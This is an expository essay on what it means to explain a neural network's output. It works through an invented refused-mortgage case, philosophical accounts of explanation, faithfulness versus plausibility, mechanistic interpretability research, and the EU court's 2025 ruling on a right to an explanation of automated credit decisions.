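# What it means to explain a neural network's behaviour: explaining models, explaining outputs, and the role of meaning

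## Background: a refused mortgage and the questions it raises

A neural network is a computer program that turns a list of numbers into another number, or another list, through many small calculations. People design the outline of these calculations, and training on many examples then sets most of the values that determine the result. Lenders, doctors and courts act on the outputs of such programs, but often nobody, including the people who built the program, can say why it produced a particular output. An explanation of a neural network's behaviour is meant to show why. Researchers in explainable AI, or interpretability, have built many tools for producing explanations, but they and the philosophers who study their work disagree about what a good one has to contain.

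In *Making AI Intelligible*, the philosophers Cappelen and Dever (2021) introduce the problem through an invented bank customer, Lucie, who wants to buy a house. On her bank's website she enters her financial history, gives the bank the passwords to her social media accounts and lets it look up her credit score. Within a few minutes the bank declines her mortgage application. Her score is 550, which counts as very poor. No human takes a direct part in the decision. A neural network called SmartCredit calculates the score, and another part of the software rejects the application based on that score.

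SmartCredit, the trained network, is the model: a fixed function from inputs to outputs. The system is the whole product around the model, including the part that compares scores with the bank's lending rules. Explaining the refusal at the level of the system is easy, since Lucie's score was too low. The trouble starts when she asks about the score itself. She has three questions:

1. What does the output 550 mean?
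2. What makes it mean that?
3. Which meaningful considerations led SmartCredit to it?

The bank can tell Lucie that 550 is a credit score, which represents how creditworthy she is. But Lucie also wants to know why a number on a screen amounts to an assessment of her credit, and what in her history led to it. It could have been her low income, the late credit card payments in her early twenties, or the fact that she follows some fans of French film on Twitter. Cappelen and Dever give her a practical motive for asking, which is that she would like to do better next time. They also give her a moral one, which is that a decision is easier to accept as not arbitrary when it has an intelligible reason behind it. The bank has its own motive, because it cannot easily tell when SmartCredit is making a mistake if it does not know what drives the scores.

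### How a network computes its output

The bank first tries to answer Lucie by showing her how SmartCredit works. Its basic unit is the neuron, a small piece of arithmetic. A neuron takes several numbers and multiplies each by a weight, which sets how much that number counts. It adds the results together with a constant, called the bias, and applies a simple function to the total. The result is the neuron's activation for that input. One common function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces a negative total with zero and leaves any other total unchanged, so ReLU(x) = max(0, x).

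A single neuron is enough for a crude lending rule. Let a be 1 if an applicant has a high income and 0 if not, and let b be 1 if the applicant has high savings and 0 if not. Give both inputs a weight of 1 and set the bias to −1. The output is then

f = max(0, a + b − 1)

and there are only four possible applicants:

| High income (a) | High savings (b) | a + b − 1 | Output f |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
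| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If 1 stands for "approve", this network approves exactly those applicants who have both a high income and high savings. Bates (2026) points out in *A PyTorch Library of Turing-Complete Neural Networks* that the formula is the logical operation AND, which one neuron computes exactly, provided the inputs are always 0 or 1.

Larger networks arrange neurons in layers. The first layer works on the input data, each later layer works on the activations of the layer before it, and the last layer produces the output. SmartCredit's input for Lucie is a list of about 100,000 whole numbers. One of them is her number of Twitter followers, and another counts how often she has "liked" commercial posts on Facebook. The network has ten layers of 128 neurons, and its final output is always a number between 1 and 1000. Every neuron in one layer connects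 to every neuron in the next, which gives 9 × 128 × 128 connections, or about 150,000, each with its own weight. (That figure covers only the connections between neurons. Joining 100,000 inputs to each of the 128 neurons in the first layer would take another 12.8 million weights.)

Training, rather than a programmer, finds these weights by correcting errors a little at a time. If the one-neuron network's bias had started at −0.5 instead of −1, an applicant with a high income and low savings would get 0.5 where the right answer is 0, and an applicant with both high would get 1.5 where the right answer is 1. If the error is the square of the gap between the output and the right answer, three of the four applicants contribute 0.25 each, for a total of 0.75. Moving the bias to −0.6 cuts the total to 0.48, and further steps in the same direction bring it to zero at −1. In a large network, calculus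 gives the direction that reduces the error for all the weights at once.

SmartCredit's right answers came from human credit assessors, who had scored the millions of old cases in the programmers' database. Training pushed the network's outputs closer and closer to those scores. Cappelen and Dever note that with other examples, the same starting program could have ended up guessing people's political affiliation or their favourite films. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) make the general point that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn."

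### Why seeing every number is not enough

The bank hides nothing from Lucie and lets her watch her 100,000 numbers pass through the layers until the network outputs 550. She points to a neuron in the middle of the network, whose first output number is 13,483, and asks what that number has to do with her creditworthiness. The bank replies that the number means nothing by itself, and that it can learn something only from the network as a whole. When she asks about her income and her late payments, the bank can show her where those entries are in the input, but it can then only point to the millions of operations that follow.

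So the network is hard to explain for reasons other than secrecy. Barez and colleagues observe that artificial networks are unusually open to study, because researchers can read and alter their internal states directly, which they cannot readily do with a living brain. Part of the difficulty is that the network contains more numbers than anyone can hold in mind. But size cannot be the whole difficulty. Bates describes software that builds networks to carry out a given procedure step by step, without training. Those networks have many layers, yet every weight has a known purpose, because the builder put it there for that purpose. SmartCredit's weights were produced by error correction, which does not record what each weight is for.

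The one-neuron network raises a different problem. Anyone can follow all of its arithmetic, but nothing in the formula max(0, a + b − 1) refers to income or savings. The same formula could be used in a fire alarm that sounds only when one sensor detects smoke and another detects heat. A reader knows that a concerns income only because the description of the network included that fact. Lucie's question about what makes 550 an assessment of her credit raises the same problem on a larger scale, and more arithmetic does not obviously help answer it.

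### One output or the whole model

Lucie is asking about one output. A single-output explanation, often called a local explanation, explains why the model gave a particular output for a particular input. A whole-model explanation, often called a global explanation, describes how the model behaves across a stated range of inputs. For the one-neuron network, "the output is 1 when income and savings are both high, and 0 otherwise" is a whole-model explanation covering all four possible inputs. "This applicant got 0 because her savings are low" is a single-output explanation for the applicant with a = 1 and b = 0.

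In a case this small, the rule for the whole model determines every individual output, but rougher statements about the model do not. For example, of the two possible inputs with a high income, one leads to an output of 1 and the other to 0. A high earner who knows only this can't tell which result is hers. The same distinction appears in research on internal mechanisms. Barez and colleagues distinguish work that looks for the parts of a network behind a general capability, such as comparing numbers, from work that traces how the network reached its output for one particular query.

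### Faithful explanations and convincing ones

Suppose the applicant with a high income and low savings receives a letter saying that she was refused because her income was too low. That explanation is false of this network, because her income input is already 1, and changing her savings input from 0 to 1 would have changed the output. She may well believe the letter anyway, since lenders do refuse people for that reason.

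Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, give the standard names for two qualities that an explanation can have separately. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process that led the model to its output. An explanation can easily be plausible without being faithful. For example, a second program could be trained on explanations written by people and then used to comment on the first program's decisions. Its comments would sound right, but they need not reflect what the first program did. Jacovi and Goldberg consider a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation that the judge takes to be accurate. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in this situation.

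They also warn against treating usefulness as proof of faithfulness. Their example is an invented program that highlights words in a text to explain a model's answers. It highlights random meaningful words when the answer is correct and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users would learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and so make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached any answer.

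Faithfulness comes in degrees. An explanation is simpler than the process it describes, so it leaves something out, and that omission will matter for some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want researchers to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given use, and to stop dismissing methods because of a single counterexample.

Researchers differ, however, on what an explanation has to be faithful to. For Jacovi and Goldberg, it is the model's "true reasoning process". Shanklin, Němeček and Biega's *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), which uses consumer credit as its case study, requires an explanation to accurately represent the model's behaviour for a particular input. It shows that existing measures of this can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes testing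 whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs.

A second small network shows why the choice matters. It has two neurons, and its output is

g = max(0, a − max(0, 1 − b)).

The inner neuron, max(0, 1 − b), has an activation of 1 exactly when savings are low, and that activation cancels out a high income. For all four applicants, g gives the same output as f. The explanation "the network first checks for low savings and then discounts the income" describes the steps inside g but misdescribes f, which has no such inner neuron. It would still help an observer predict either network equally well, so someone who cares only about behaviour can call it faithful to both. On the stricter understanding, faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what produced the output, so this explanation is faithful only to g.

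### Vehicle, content and the word "feature"

Saying that the inner neuron of g "checks for low savings" means both that the network contains a certain number and that this number is about savings. Philosophers distinguish the vehicle, the physical or computational item that does the representing, from the content, which is what it represents. In the forum post *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* (2024), the philosopher Iwan Williams gives the example of a map, where the lines on the paper are the vehicle and the territory is the content. In Lucie's case, the digits 550 are a vehicle, and their content, if the bank is right, is how creditworthy she is. The number 13,483 in the middle of SmartCredit is a candidate vehicle, but Lucie cannot find out whether it has any content.

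Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that the distinction separates two lines of research. Researchers may ask what a model represents, for instance whether a language model represents facts about the world or only patterns among words. They may also ask which items inside the model do the representing, such as single neurons or patterns spread over many neurons. Neither line of research settles what makes an item represent cats and not dogs, or cats and not merely cat-shaped things. A theory of content would answer that question, and Lucie is looking for such a theory when she asks what makes 550 mean what it does.

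In neural network research, the word "feature" blurs the distinction. Williams's forum post collects examples from two influential papers. In 2020, Olah and colleagues wrote that "features are connected by weights", which can only be true of things inside a network. They also wrote that a network has neurons for recognising "dog related features, including heads", which are parts of dogs. Elhage and colleagues also used the word in both senses in 2022.

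Recent papers use "feature" in different ways. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure among a network's activations, which makes it a vehicle, though their definition also ties it to a concept. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) also places features inside the model. Its candidates include individual neurons, directions among activations (particular weighted combinations of many neurons) and components of circuits, which are connected sets of parts said to carry out one task. In *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026), a feature is a pattern in the input data that a layer of the network encodes. This makes it a content, and the paper calls the direction that encodes it a "feature vector". Many researchers also call each entry in the input a feature, as in "feature attribution", the practice of scoring each part of an input by its contribution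 to the output.

The ambiguity has practical consequences. If an engineer tells Lucie that SmartCredit "has a late-payment feature", they may mean that late payments appear in the input list, that some internal activation rises when they do, or that this activation represents late payments. The data shows whether late payments are in the input list, and measurements can show whether the activation rises. Whether the activation represents late payments depends on what representation requires.

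The central dispute is whether a faithful explanation of Lucie's score must include what SmartCredit's internal states mean, or whether it can be complete if it only describes which parts produced which effects. Cappelen and Dever hold that giving Lucie reasons requires meanings, because reasons have content. The sceptical engineer they invent as an opponent replies that 550 is "just a number" from a reliable piece of software. Those who think an explanation needs meanings also disagree about whether the network's internal workings alone determine them, or whether its training history and surroundings do too.

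## What counts as an explanation: accounts from the philosophy of science

Philosophers of science have argued since the 1940s about what separates an explanation from a true description. A bird guide can describe a species accurately without explaining anything about it. The main accounts of explanation differ over what such a description lacks, and Lucie would get a different kind of answer about her 550 from each.

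### Deriving the score from a rule

Carl Hempel's deductive-nomological model ("nomological" means roughly "lawful") treats an explanation as an argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, the premises must be true, the conclusion must follow logically from them, and at least one premise must be a law of nature that the argument needs. For example, an astronomer can derive the future position of Mars from Newton's laws and the masses, positions and velocities of Mars and the Sun.

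The one-neuron lending network fits this pattern. The formula f = max(0, a + b − 1) serves as the law, the applicant's inputs a = 1 and b = 0 are the particular facts, and the output 0 follows from them. Lucie's case has the same form, but its premises include her 100,000 inputs and about 13 million weights.

SmartCredit's formula describes one bank's software, so it is hardly a law of nature, but like a law it determines what would have happened in other cases, here the score for any other input. Hempel contrasted laws with accidental truths, such as the fact that every member of a certain school board in 1964 was bald. We can't infer from that fact that a new member would have been bald too. Philosophers also disagree about whether the rough generalisations of biology and economics count as laws, so the difficulty of deciding what counts as a law isn't peculiar to networks.

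A more serious problem is that some derivations meet all of Hempel's conditions but explain nothing. One can derive the length of a flagpole's shadow from the pole's height and the angle of the sun. One can also derive the height from the shadow and the angle, but the shadow doesn't explain why the pole is that tall. Similarly, the lending network's output is 1 only when a and b are both 1, so anyone who knows the formula can derive an approved applicant's high savings from her approval, but the approval doesn't explain her savings.

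A deduction from a true generalisation can also fail to explain its conclusion because a premise is irrelevant. In Wesley Salmon's example, a man regularly takes birth control pills. No man who does so becomes pregnant, so it follows that he will not, but the pills have nothing to do with it. Similarly, the lending network refuses every applicant who both has low savings and follows fans of French film, even though following them has no bearing on the refusal.

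### Looking for what changes the odds

Salmon's first remedy was to count only factors that change probabilities. Within a population A, a factor C is statistically relevant to an outcome B if

P(B | A and C) ≠ P(B | A).

The explainer then divides the population into groups with different probabilities, and stops when no further division changes them. Suppose the bank's records on 1,000 applicants look like this:

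| Group | Applicants | With a low score | Followers of French film fans | Followers with a low score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low income | 400 | 200 (50%) | 200 | 100 (50%) |
| Higher income | 600 | 60 (10%) | 100 | 10 (10%) |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 260 (26%) | 300 | 110 (37%) |

Within each income group, following film fans makes no difference to an applicant's chance of a low score, although it looks relevant in the whole population, where 37% of followers have low scores compared with 26% of all applicants. If no other factor matters either, the explanation of Lucie's low score consists of the overall figure, the figures for the two income groups, and the fact that she belongs to the lower-income group. Unlike Hempel's account of statistical explanation, Salmon's does not require the outcome to be probable. On Salmon's account, a high earner's low score has as good an explanation as Lucie's,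 even though only one in ten high earners has a low score.

This account cannot distinguish between causal arrangements that produce the same statistics. If the people with low incomes in the bank's records were exactly the people who followed film fans, the bank could not tell from the records which of the two entries SmartCredit was using. It could find out by changing one entry, leaving the other alone and running the model again.

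### Tracing the mechanism

Salmon later thought that explaining an event means tracing the physical processes and interactions that lead to it, such as the paths of two billiard balls and their collision. The new mechanists, a more recent group of philosophers, think that explaining a phenomenon means identifying the parts of a system and the activities by which those parts together produce it. In SmartCredit, the parts could be neurons and layers, and the activities would be receiving, transforming and passing on numbers.

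But a trace can include irrelevant details. A cue ball carries both momentum and a smear of chalk into a collision, and only the momentum affects where the balls go next. The philosopher Christopher Hitchcock pointed out that tracing the process does not by itself show which of the two matters. Similarly, a list of all 1,280 activations that SmartCredit computes for Lucie does not show which ones matter to its output.

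A complete trace of Lucie's case also would not show whether very different activations could have ended in 550. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar case, a gas that expands into a larger container. Following each of its 6 × 10²³ molecules would not reveal that a vast number of other paths would have led to the same final pressure.

James Woodward's interventionist account deals with both problems by basing explanation on what would happen if something were different. An intervention changes one factor in a way that can affect the outcome only through that factor. In the second lending network, g = max(0, a − max(0, 1 − b)), the applicant with a high income and low savings has an inner neuron activation of 1 and an output of 0. Setting that activation to 0 and leaving everything else alone raises the output to 1, so the activation made the difference to her output.

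Grimsley, in *Causal and Non-Causal Explanations of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that this approach fails for deep networks because they have so many interconnected neurons that nobody can intervene cleanly on one of them, and so nobody can establish what depends on what. The claim about intervention is hard to accept, because a researcher can overwrite a single activation in a running program. Grimsley also argues, more plausibly, that no human could understand the complete record of dependencies, but the causes exist whether or not anyone can understand them all.

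### Why 550 rather than 700

When people explain an event, they select among its real causes. The philosopher Lipton, in *Making a Difference*, notes that oxygen and a spark both cause a fire, but normally only the spark explains it. One natural reason is that people who ask about a fire want to know why it broke out then, when there had been oxygen all along.

Bas van Fraassen built this into an account of explanation. A why-question asks why one thing happened rather than certain alternatives, which he calls the contrast class. In his example, someone asking why an electrical conductor is bent may want to know why this one is bent when another is straight, or why it is bent now when it was straight before. Lucie could ask why she got 550 when her neighbour got 700, or when she herself got 700 last year. She could also ask what would have had to be different for her to get 700 today.

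The right explanation can depend on the choice of contrast. Suppose Lucie would have scored 640 without the late payments, and 700 if she had also had a higher income. The late payments then explain why she got 550 rather than 640, but only partly explain why she got 550 rather than 700. In the one-neuron network, no single factor explains why an applicant with a low income and low savings gets an output of 0, since changing either one alone leaves the output the same.

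In van Fraassen's account, context also determines what kind of fact is relevant to the answer. Philip Kitcher and Salmon objected that this allows far too many things to count as explanations. With a suitable notion of relevance, the positions of the planets could "explain" the time of someone's death. Their objection does not apply to the contrast itself. Naming the alternative makes Lucie's question definite, and researchers can then test whether a proposed answer is true by intervening on the model.

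### A derivation nobody can follow

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, argue that neural networks need no new theory of explanation, because the familiar accounts already apply. Their example is a medical network that grades the density of breast tissue in mammograms. The grade it gives an image can be derived from its weights and the image's pixel values. Facts about its training on 41,479 mammograms give a statistical explanation of why its grades tend to be accurate (in testing, it matched the experts' choice among four grades 77% of the time). Its layers and the signals between them provide a mechanistic explanation.

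None of these accounts limits how long an explanation can be. If ten laws together imply one simpler law, a derivation from the ten still counts as an explanation, and so does a mechanism with more parts. Erasmus and colleagues conclude that added complexity can make an explanation harder to understand but never makes the phenomenon less explainable. Understanding also depends on the person, so an explanation that satisfies the engineer who built a network may be useless to a radiologist. On this view, SmartCredit is already explainable, and the bank gave Lucie an explanation when it showed her all the numbers.

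Such a derivation may not deserve to be called an explanation. Some philosophers hold that an explanation has to suit its audience, and Hempel's own defence of derivations suggests the same. He thought a derivation helps us understand an event by showing that it was to be expected, but nobody can see this from a derivation with 13 million weights among its premises. Erasmus and colleagues mention the computer-checked proof of the four-colour theorem, whose reasoning may also be too long to hold in mind. That proof is still valuable because it establishes that the theorem is true, whereas Lucie already knows that her score is 550. Working through the derivation would amount to running SmartCredit by hand.

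The derivation's length is only part of the problem, since the argument about birth control pills is three lines long and explains nothing. The derivation treats Lucie's income and her fondness for French film alike, as two entries among 100,000. Given enough time, a reader could find out which entries mattered by using the same formula to calculate the scores for other inputs. Erasmus and colleagues can fairly call the derivation an explanation of the output, but it does not tell Lucie what made the difference to her score.

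They agree that something more is needed, and they call it interpretation: turning one explanation into another that is easier to understand. A model is interpretable, in their sense, if someone can do this for it. (Grimsley uses the words differently and calls an algorithm interpretable if a complete account of how its steps relate exists, which is close to what Erasmus and colleagues mean by explainable.)

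Narrowing what an explanation covers can make it easier to understand. For example, a network that computes the absolute value |x| has a simpler description for positive inputs, where the output is x. Another way is to approximate the network with a simpler kind of model, such as a decision tree, which reaches its output through a series of yes-or-no questions. But in practice, trees that closely match a useful network tend to be so large that they are hard to follow too.

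### Taking the whole model apart

Much research in explainable AI produces simpler explanations of this sort for particular people and purposes. LIME, a widely used method, fits a simple weighted sum to a model's outputs around a single input and reports which parts of the input carried the most weight. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, call this a "divide-and-conquer" strategy. They accept that it can help someone in Lucie's position, but object that even a large collection of such explanations does not show how a trained model works as a whole, or what it will do with unfamiliar inputs.

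Their example is CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. When someone sticks a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classifies the apple as a phone. Ordinary reliability tests had not revealed this weakness. A method that highlights the label as important is correct, but it doesn't explain why the model relies on labels. By studying the model's internals, researchers found neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. Anyone who knows about these neurons can predict similar mistakes with other labels.

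A whole-model explanation, in the usual sense, need not reveal the model's internal organisation. One example is a graph of how SmartCredit's average output changes with income. To uncover the internal organisation, Kästner and Crook recommend studying networks as biologists study organisms. Researchers would break a capacity down into smaller functions, find the parts that carry them out, and test the result by rebuilding it.

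Their main case is the work of Olah and colleagues on InceptionV1, an image classifier. The team generated images that strongly activated particular neurons, sorted the neurons into families, and found some that seemed to respond to curves. They then followed the connections back towards the input to see how earlier neurons contributed. To rule out that the neurons recognised only certain curved objects, the team tested them on artificial curves with different fills and colours. One team member also built a curve detector by setting the weights by hand, and it responded much as the original did. The original circuit spans five layers and has more than 50,000 parameters, but a few sentences can describe the procedure it carries out.

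The hand-built copy is good evidence, because a mistaken account of the circuit would probably not have reproduced its behaviour. But the case covers only curve detection in the early layers of one network, which is far from explaining how InceptionV1 recognises a dog. In response to doubts about scaling the approach up, Kästner and Crook argue that patterns recur within large models, so nobody has to inspect billions of parameters one at a time, and that discoveries about one model may carry over to others. Critics point out that biologists still cannot explain the brain, but Kästner and Crook reply that researchers know every weight in a network and can run any experiment they like on it. These are reasons to try the approach, but they do not guarantee success. Kästner and Crook expect it to be worth the effort mainly where the stakes are high.

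Williams and colleagues reject the assumption that there is one correct way to divide a network into parts. They discuss sparse autoencoders, second networks that rewrite a model's activations as combinations of a few items from a large learned dictionary. Depending on its settings, a sparse autoencoder may produce a few broad items or many narrow ones for the same model. Williams and colleagues compare this with biology, where one scientist studies an organ and another studies the cells inside it, and neither has the only real mechanism. Other researchers often treat the variation as a failure to find the true parts.

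If SmartCredit has an internal pattern for payment history, a finer analysis might split it into late card payments and late rent. A manager who wants to know whether payment history matters needs only the broad pattern, while an engineer correcting a mistake about rent needs the finer split. Williams and colleagues would judge each division by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. This constrains the analysis, because the one-neuron network has no inner neuron for low savings at any level of detail. Kästner and Crook can accept most of this, because they also let the relevant parts depend on what the investigator wants to know.

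Williams and colleagues also warn against treating the study of behaviour as inferior to the study of a network's internals. Studying behaviour helps researchers identify what a mechanism has to explain and choose between hypotheses about it. The most informative evidence often comes from unusual inputs and patterns of error. CLIP's mistake with the labelled apple, for example, gives researchers something much more specific to look for than its average accuracy would.

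### Simplifications that help and simplifications that mislead

An account of the curve circuit is meant to describe real parts of the network and their effects. Other explanations make the network understandable by describing something simpler in its place. Both kinds leave things out, but the second also includes claims that are false of the real network.

Some falsehoods are unacceptable in an explanation. Grimsley discusses a project by Harrison and colleagues (2017) in which one network played the video game Frogger and a second explained its moves. The second network was trained on human players' comments about their own moves, and its explanations were plausible but unfaithful. Grimsley says they describe how a player could possibly have chosen a move, but a high-stakes decision requires an account of how the choice was actually made.

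However, many falsehoods are useful in science. *SIDEs* (Sullivan, 2024) compares two false assumptions. The ideal gas law assumes that gas particles do not interact. They do, but at low pressure and high temperature their interactions barely affect how pressure, volume and temperature are related. In 2021 the Dutch health institute RIVM built a model of nitrogen pollution that, to save computation, treated nitrogen from roads as spreading only 5 kilometres and nitrogen from farms as spreading much further. Unlike the gas law's assumption, this one distorted something that affected the answer, so the model put too much of the blame on farms. The institute later dropped the assumption.

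For such cases, Sullivan uses the philosopher Michael Strevens's rule that an explanation should keep the factors that make a difference and distort only those that do not. For explanations of models, this suggests at least two tests. In these tests, b is the model and e is the simpler stand-in that explains it.

1. The stand-in gives the same output for every input: b(x) = e(x) for all x.
2. For a given decision with inputs X, removing any set Y of inputs that e treats as irrelevant leaves the model's output unchanged: b(X − Y) = b(X).

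The first test is not enough by itself, because the network g passes it as a stand-in for f despite having an inner step that f lacks. The second test applies to one decision at a time. For example, f gives 0 to the applicant with a high income and low savings. An explanation that attributes the 0 to her savings and leaves out her income passes, because the output stays at 0 whatever her income is. A letter that attributes it to her income and leaves out her savings fails, because f would have given her 1 if her savings had been high. This result depends on taking "removing" an input to mean trying its other values. If it meant setting the input to 0, the false letter would pass, because her savings entry is already 0.

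Either test can be relaxed to hold only with a certain probability. That may suit an engineer hunting for bugs, but Lucie wants the actual reason for her score, not one that is usually right for people like her. Sullivan notes that in one comparison even the best method only approached 85% agreement with the model it explained, and judges that the leading methods for scoring inputs often fail as simplifications.

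An explanation's purpose and audience also matter. Advice about what Lucie could do to get a loan, such as paying down a debt, can reasonably leave out everything she cannot change. Offered as an account of why she scored 550, the same advice could mislead her badly if it left out the largest factor. And unlike a physicist using the ideal gas law, a bank customer has no way of knowing where the explanation she is given stops working. An explanation can therefore deceive without anyone intending it. *When Explanations Deceive* (Tekkesinoglu, 2026) traces such cases to technical limits, human biases and the priorities of organisations.

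### Cause, justification and the world

People also use "explain" to ask for different things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that explaining a decision often means justifying it, whereas the accounts of Hempel, Salmon and their successors concern why things happen. If an intervention shows that following fans of French film lowered Lucie's score by 40 points, she knows one cause of the score. Measurements of SmartCredit can't settle whether the bank should count this against her, because that depends on standards of fairness and good lending.

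A reason can also justify a decision without explaining the model's output. The bank might defend the refusal by pointing out that Lucie's income is too low for the loan she wants. That could be a good reason to refuse her even if her income had no effect on the score.

Lucie may also want to know whether people who follow fans of French film really are worse at repaying loans. Sullivan separates questions about how an explanation represents a model from questions about how the model represents the world, and Lucie's question is of the second kind. Grimsley makes a related point that mathematics alone doesn't fully explain how a network tells strawberries from bananas, because the question is partly about how the fruits differ. SmartCredit's link to the world is weaker than it looks, because the programmers trained it to match scores from human assessors, not records of who repaid. If following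 film fans lowers a score, that probably reflects which applicants the assessors marked down, and the bank would need repayment records to find out whether the assessors were right.

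## What explanations are for: legal duties and experiments with users

What Lucie needs from an explanation depends on what she means to do with it. She wants to contest her score or improve it. The engineer who maintains SmartCredit wants to find its faults, and could work with an explanation that would mean nothing to her. Other people have their own reasons to ask, and they don't all need the same kind of explanation:

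| Who asks | What for | Kind of explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The person affected, such as Lucie | To contest a decision or change the next one | Single-output |
| The user, such as a loan officer or doctor | To know when to rely on the output | Single-output for the case at hand, whole-model to know where the model tends to fail |
| The engineer | To find and repair faults | Single-output to diagnose one mistake, whole-model to see how far the fault extends |
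| The regulator | To check that the model complies with the law | Mostly whole-model, single-output for an individual complaint |
| The safety researcher | To foresee harmful behaviour | Whole-model, including unfamiliar inputs |
| The scientist | To learn about the model, or about the world through it | Mostly whole-model |

*On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (Calderon and Reichart, 2024), a survey of research on language-processing models, contrasts a physician with a scientist. The physician needs to know why the model made its prediction for a particular patient, while the scientist looks for a pattern that holds across many cases.

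They also point out that a regulator may not need an explanation of each decision. It may be enough to know that a model performs about equally well for two groups of people. But such a check would miss a fault in one person's case. SmartCredit could be equally accurate for men and women and still have marked Lucie down for somebody else's late payments.

The safety researcher has a harder task, because the harmful behaviour may not have happened yet. An explanation of one past output may offer a clue, but it doesn't show what the model will do with an input nobody has tried.

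Scientists sometimes interpret a model only to learn about something else. Calderon and Reichart describe a project in which researchers interpreted a model's representations of Facebook posts and identified boredom as a new risk factor for suicidal thoughts. Because this finding is about people, it needs support from data about people as well as an accurate interpretation of the model.

To see which methods researchers choose, Calderon and Reichart retrieved over 14,000 papers and had a language model select and classify about 2,000 relevant ones. Researchers outside language processing rarely used explanations of a model's internal parts. They preferred LIME and a similar scoring method called SHAP, probably because the software is easy to use. Nearly half of their papers used explanations written in ordinary language. The popular methods may not be the ones that work.

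### Ordinary people and theorists

The philosopher Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, divides the field by audience. Explainability, in his usage, is explanation for ordinary people, especially users and those whom a decision affects. It is usually nontechnical, as when someone tells a patient why a program diagnosed a disease. Interpretability is explanation for theorists, such as a researcher who wants to know how a language model encodes facts about the world. (Erasmus and colleagues, and Grimsley, each use "interpretable" in a different sense from this.)

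Chalmers separates behavioural interpretability, which studies a model's inputs and outputs, from mechanistic interpretability, which studies its internals. He thinks mechanistic interpretability could help safety researchers learn an AI system's goals and plans.

Each audience can ask about single outputs or whole models. An engineer who traces one strange score is a theorist with a single-output question. Lucie might ask a whole-model question before she applies, such as whether a short credit history usually lowers this bank's scores.

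The two audiences also depend on each other. If the bank tells Lucie in everyday words that late payments lowered her score, somebody with technical knowledge must be able to check that they did, or the explanation is merely plausible. European courts have faced this problem in a case much like hers.

### A refused phone contract

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and seriously affect someone. A company may make them if they are necessary for a contract, if the law authorises them or if the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for a human to intervene, state their view and contest the result. Lucie's case matches an example in the regulation's preamble, the "automatic refusal of an online credit application".

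Article 15(1)(h) entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers long disagreed about whether this phrase covers the reasons for an individual decision or only a general description of the method, partly because explanation of the decision appears only in the regulation's preamble, which guides interpretation but does not itself create rights.

The main ruling on the phrase is the Court of Justice of the EU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a contract to a customer, whom the Court calls CK. It would have cost her €10 a month. The refusal relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, which rated her as not creditworthy enough. (The Court had already held in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a score counts as an automated decision if another company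 draws strongly on it.)

Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". It refused to say more, saying that its method was a trade secret. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this was insufficient, but the city authority responsible for enforcing the ruling decided that the company had done enough. CK went back to court. By then there were clear signs that the company's account was false, because the information it had sent her indicated very good credit.

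The Court of Justice of the EU held that people in CK's position have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of its result. The company must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data concisely and intelligibly, so that she can understand which of her data it used, even if the calculation is complex. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step does not satisfy this duty, because neither is concise and intelligible enough.

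The bank's first answer to Lucie would therefore not satisfy the law. It gave her all the numbers, which Erasmus and colleagues would count as an explanation, but the law requires an explanation she can use.

### What a sufficient answer could look like

The Court of Justice of the EU suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data about her would have led to a different result. For the one-neuron lending network, an applicant with a high income and low savings could learn that high savings would have got her approved. Woodward bases explanation on what-if facts of this kind.

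Giving such an answer is harder than it looks. A bank that tests one entry at a time would find nothing to tell an applicant whose income and savings are both low, although both matter. SmartCredit has 100,000 entries, so many combinations of changes could have raised Lucie's score, and the bank has to choose which to mention. It could truthfully tell her about her income and leave out the French film fans.

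The words "actually applied" make faithfulness a legal requirement, at least to some degree, so a convincing description of some other procedure is not enough. If Dun & Bradstreet's real assessment differed from the one it described to CK, the Court required the company to explain the difference and how it reached the real result.

But the suggested what-if answer describes only the network's behaviour. Every true answer of this kind about the lending network f is also true of g, even though g has an extra inner step. A bank could answer correctly without looking at the network's internal activations or saying what they mean. A stricter reading of "procedure" might require more, but the Court insists on brevity, so customers are unlikely to receive an account of internal mechanisms.

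CK also needed a way to check whether an explanation was true. An expert appointed by the Vienna court had recommended giving her the formula, her value for each factor, and the ranges of data that receive the same value. The expert also recommended giving her a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so she could check the company's account. The Court of Justice of the EU did not adopt this list. Instead, it held that a company wanting to protect trade secrets or other people's data must show the material to a court or supervisory authority, which then decides how much the customer may see. It also held that Austria could not keep a rule that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake.

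This procedure gives Chalmers's two audiences different material. Lucie would receive a short account in plain language, and an authority with technical staff could compare it with the protected details. The authority's formal task is to decide what she may see, so the procedure would help her only if the authority also made that comparison.

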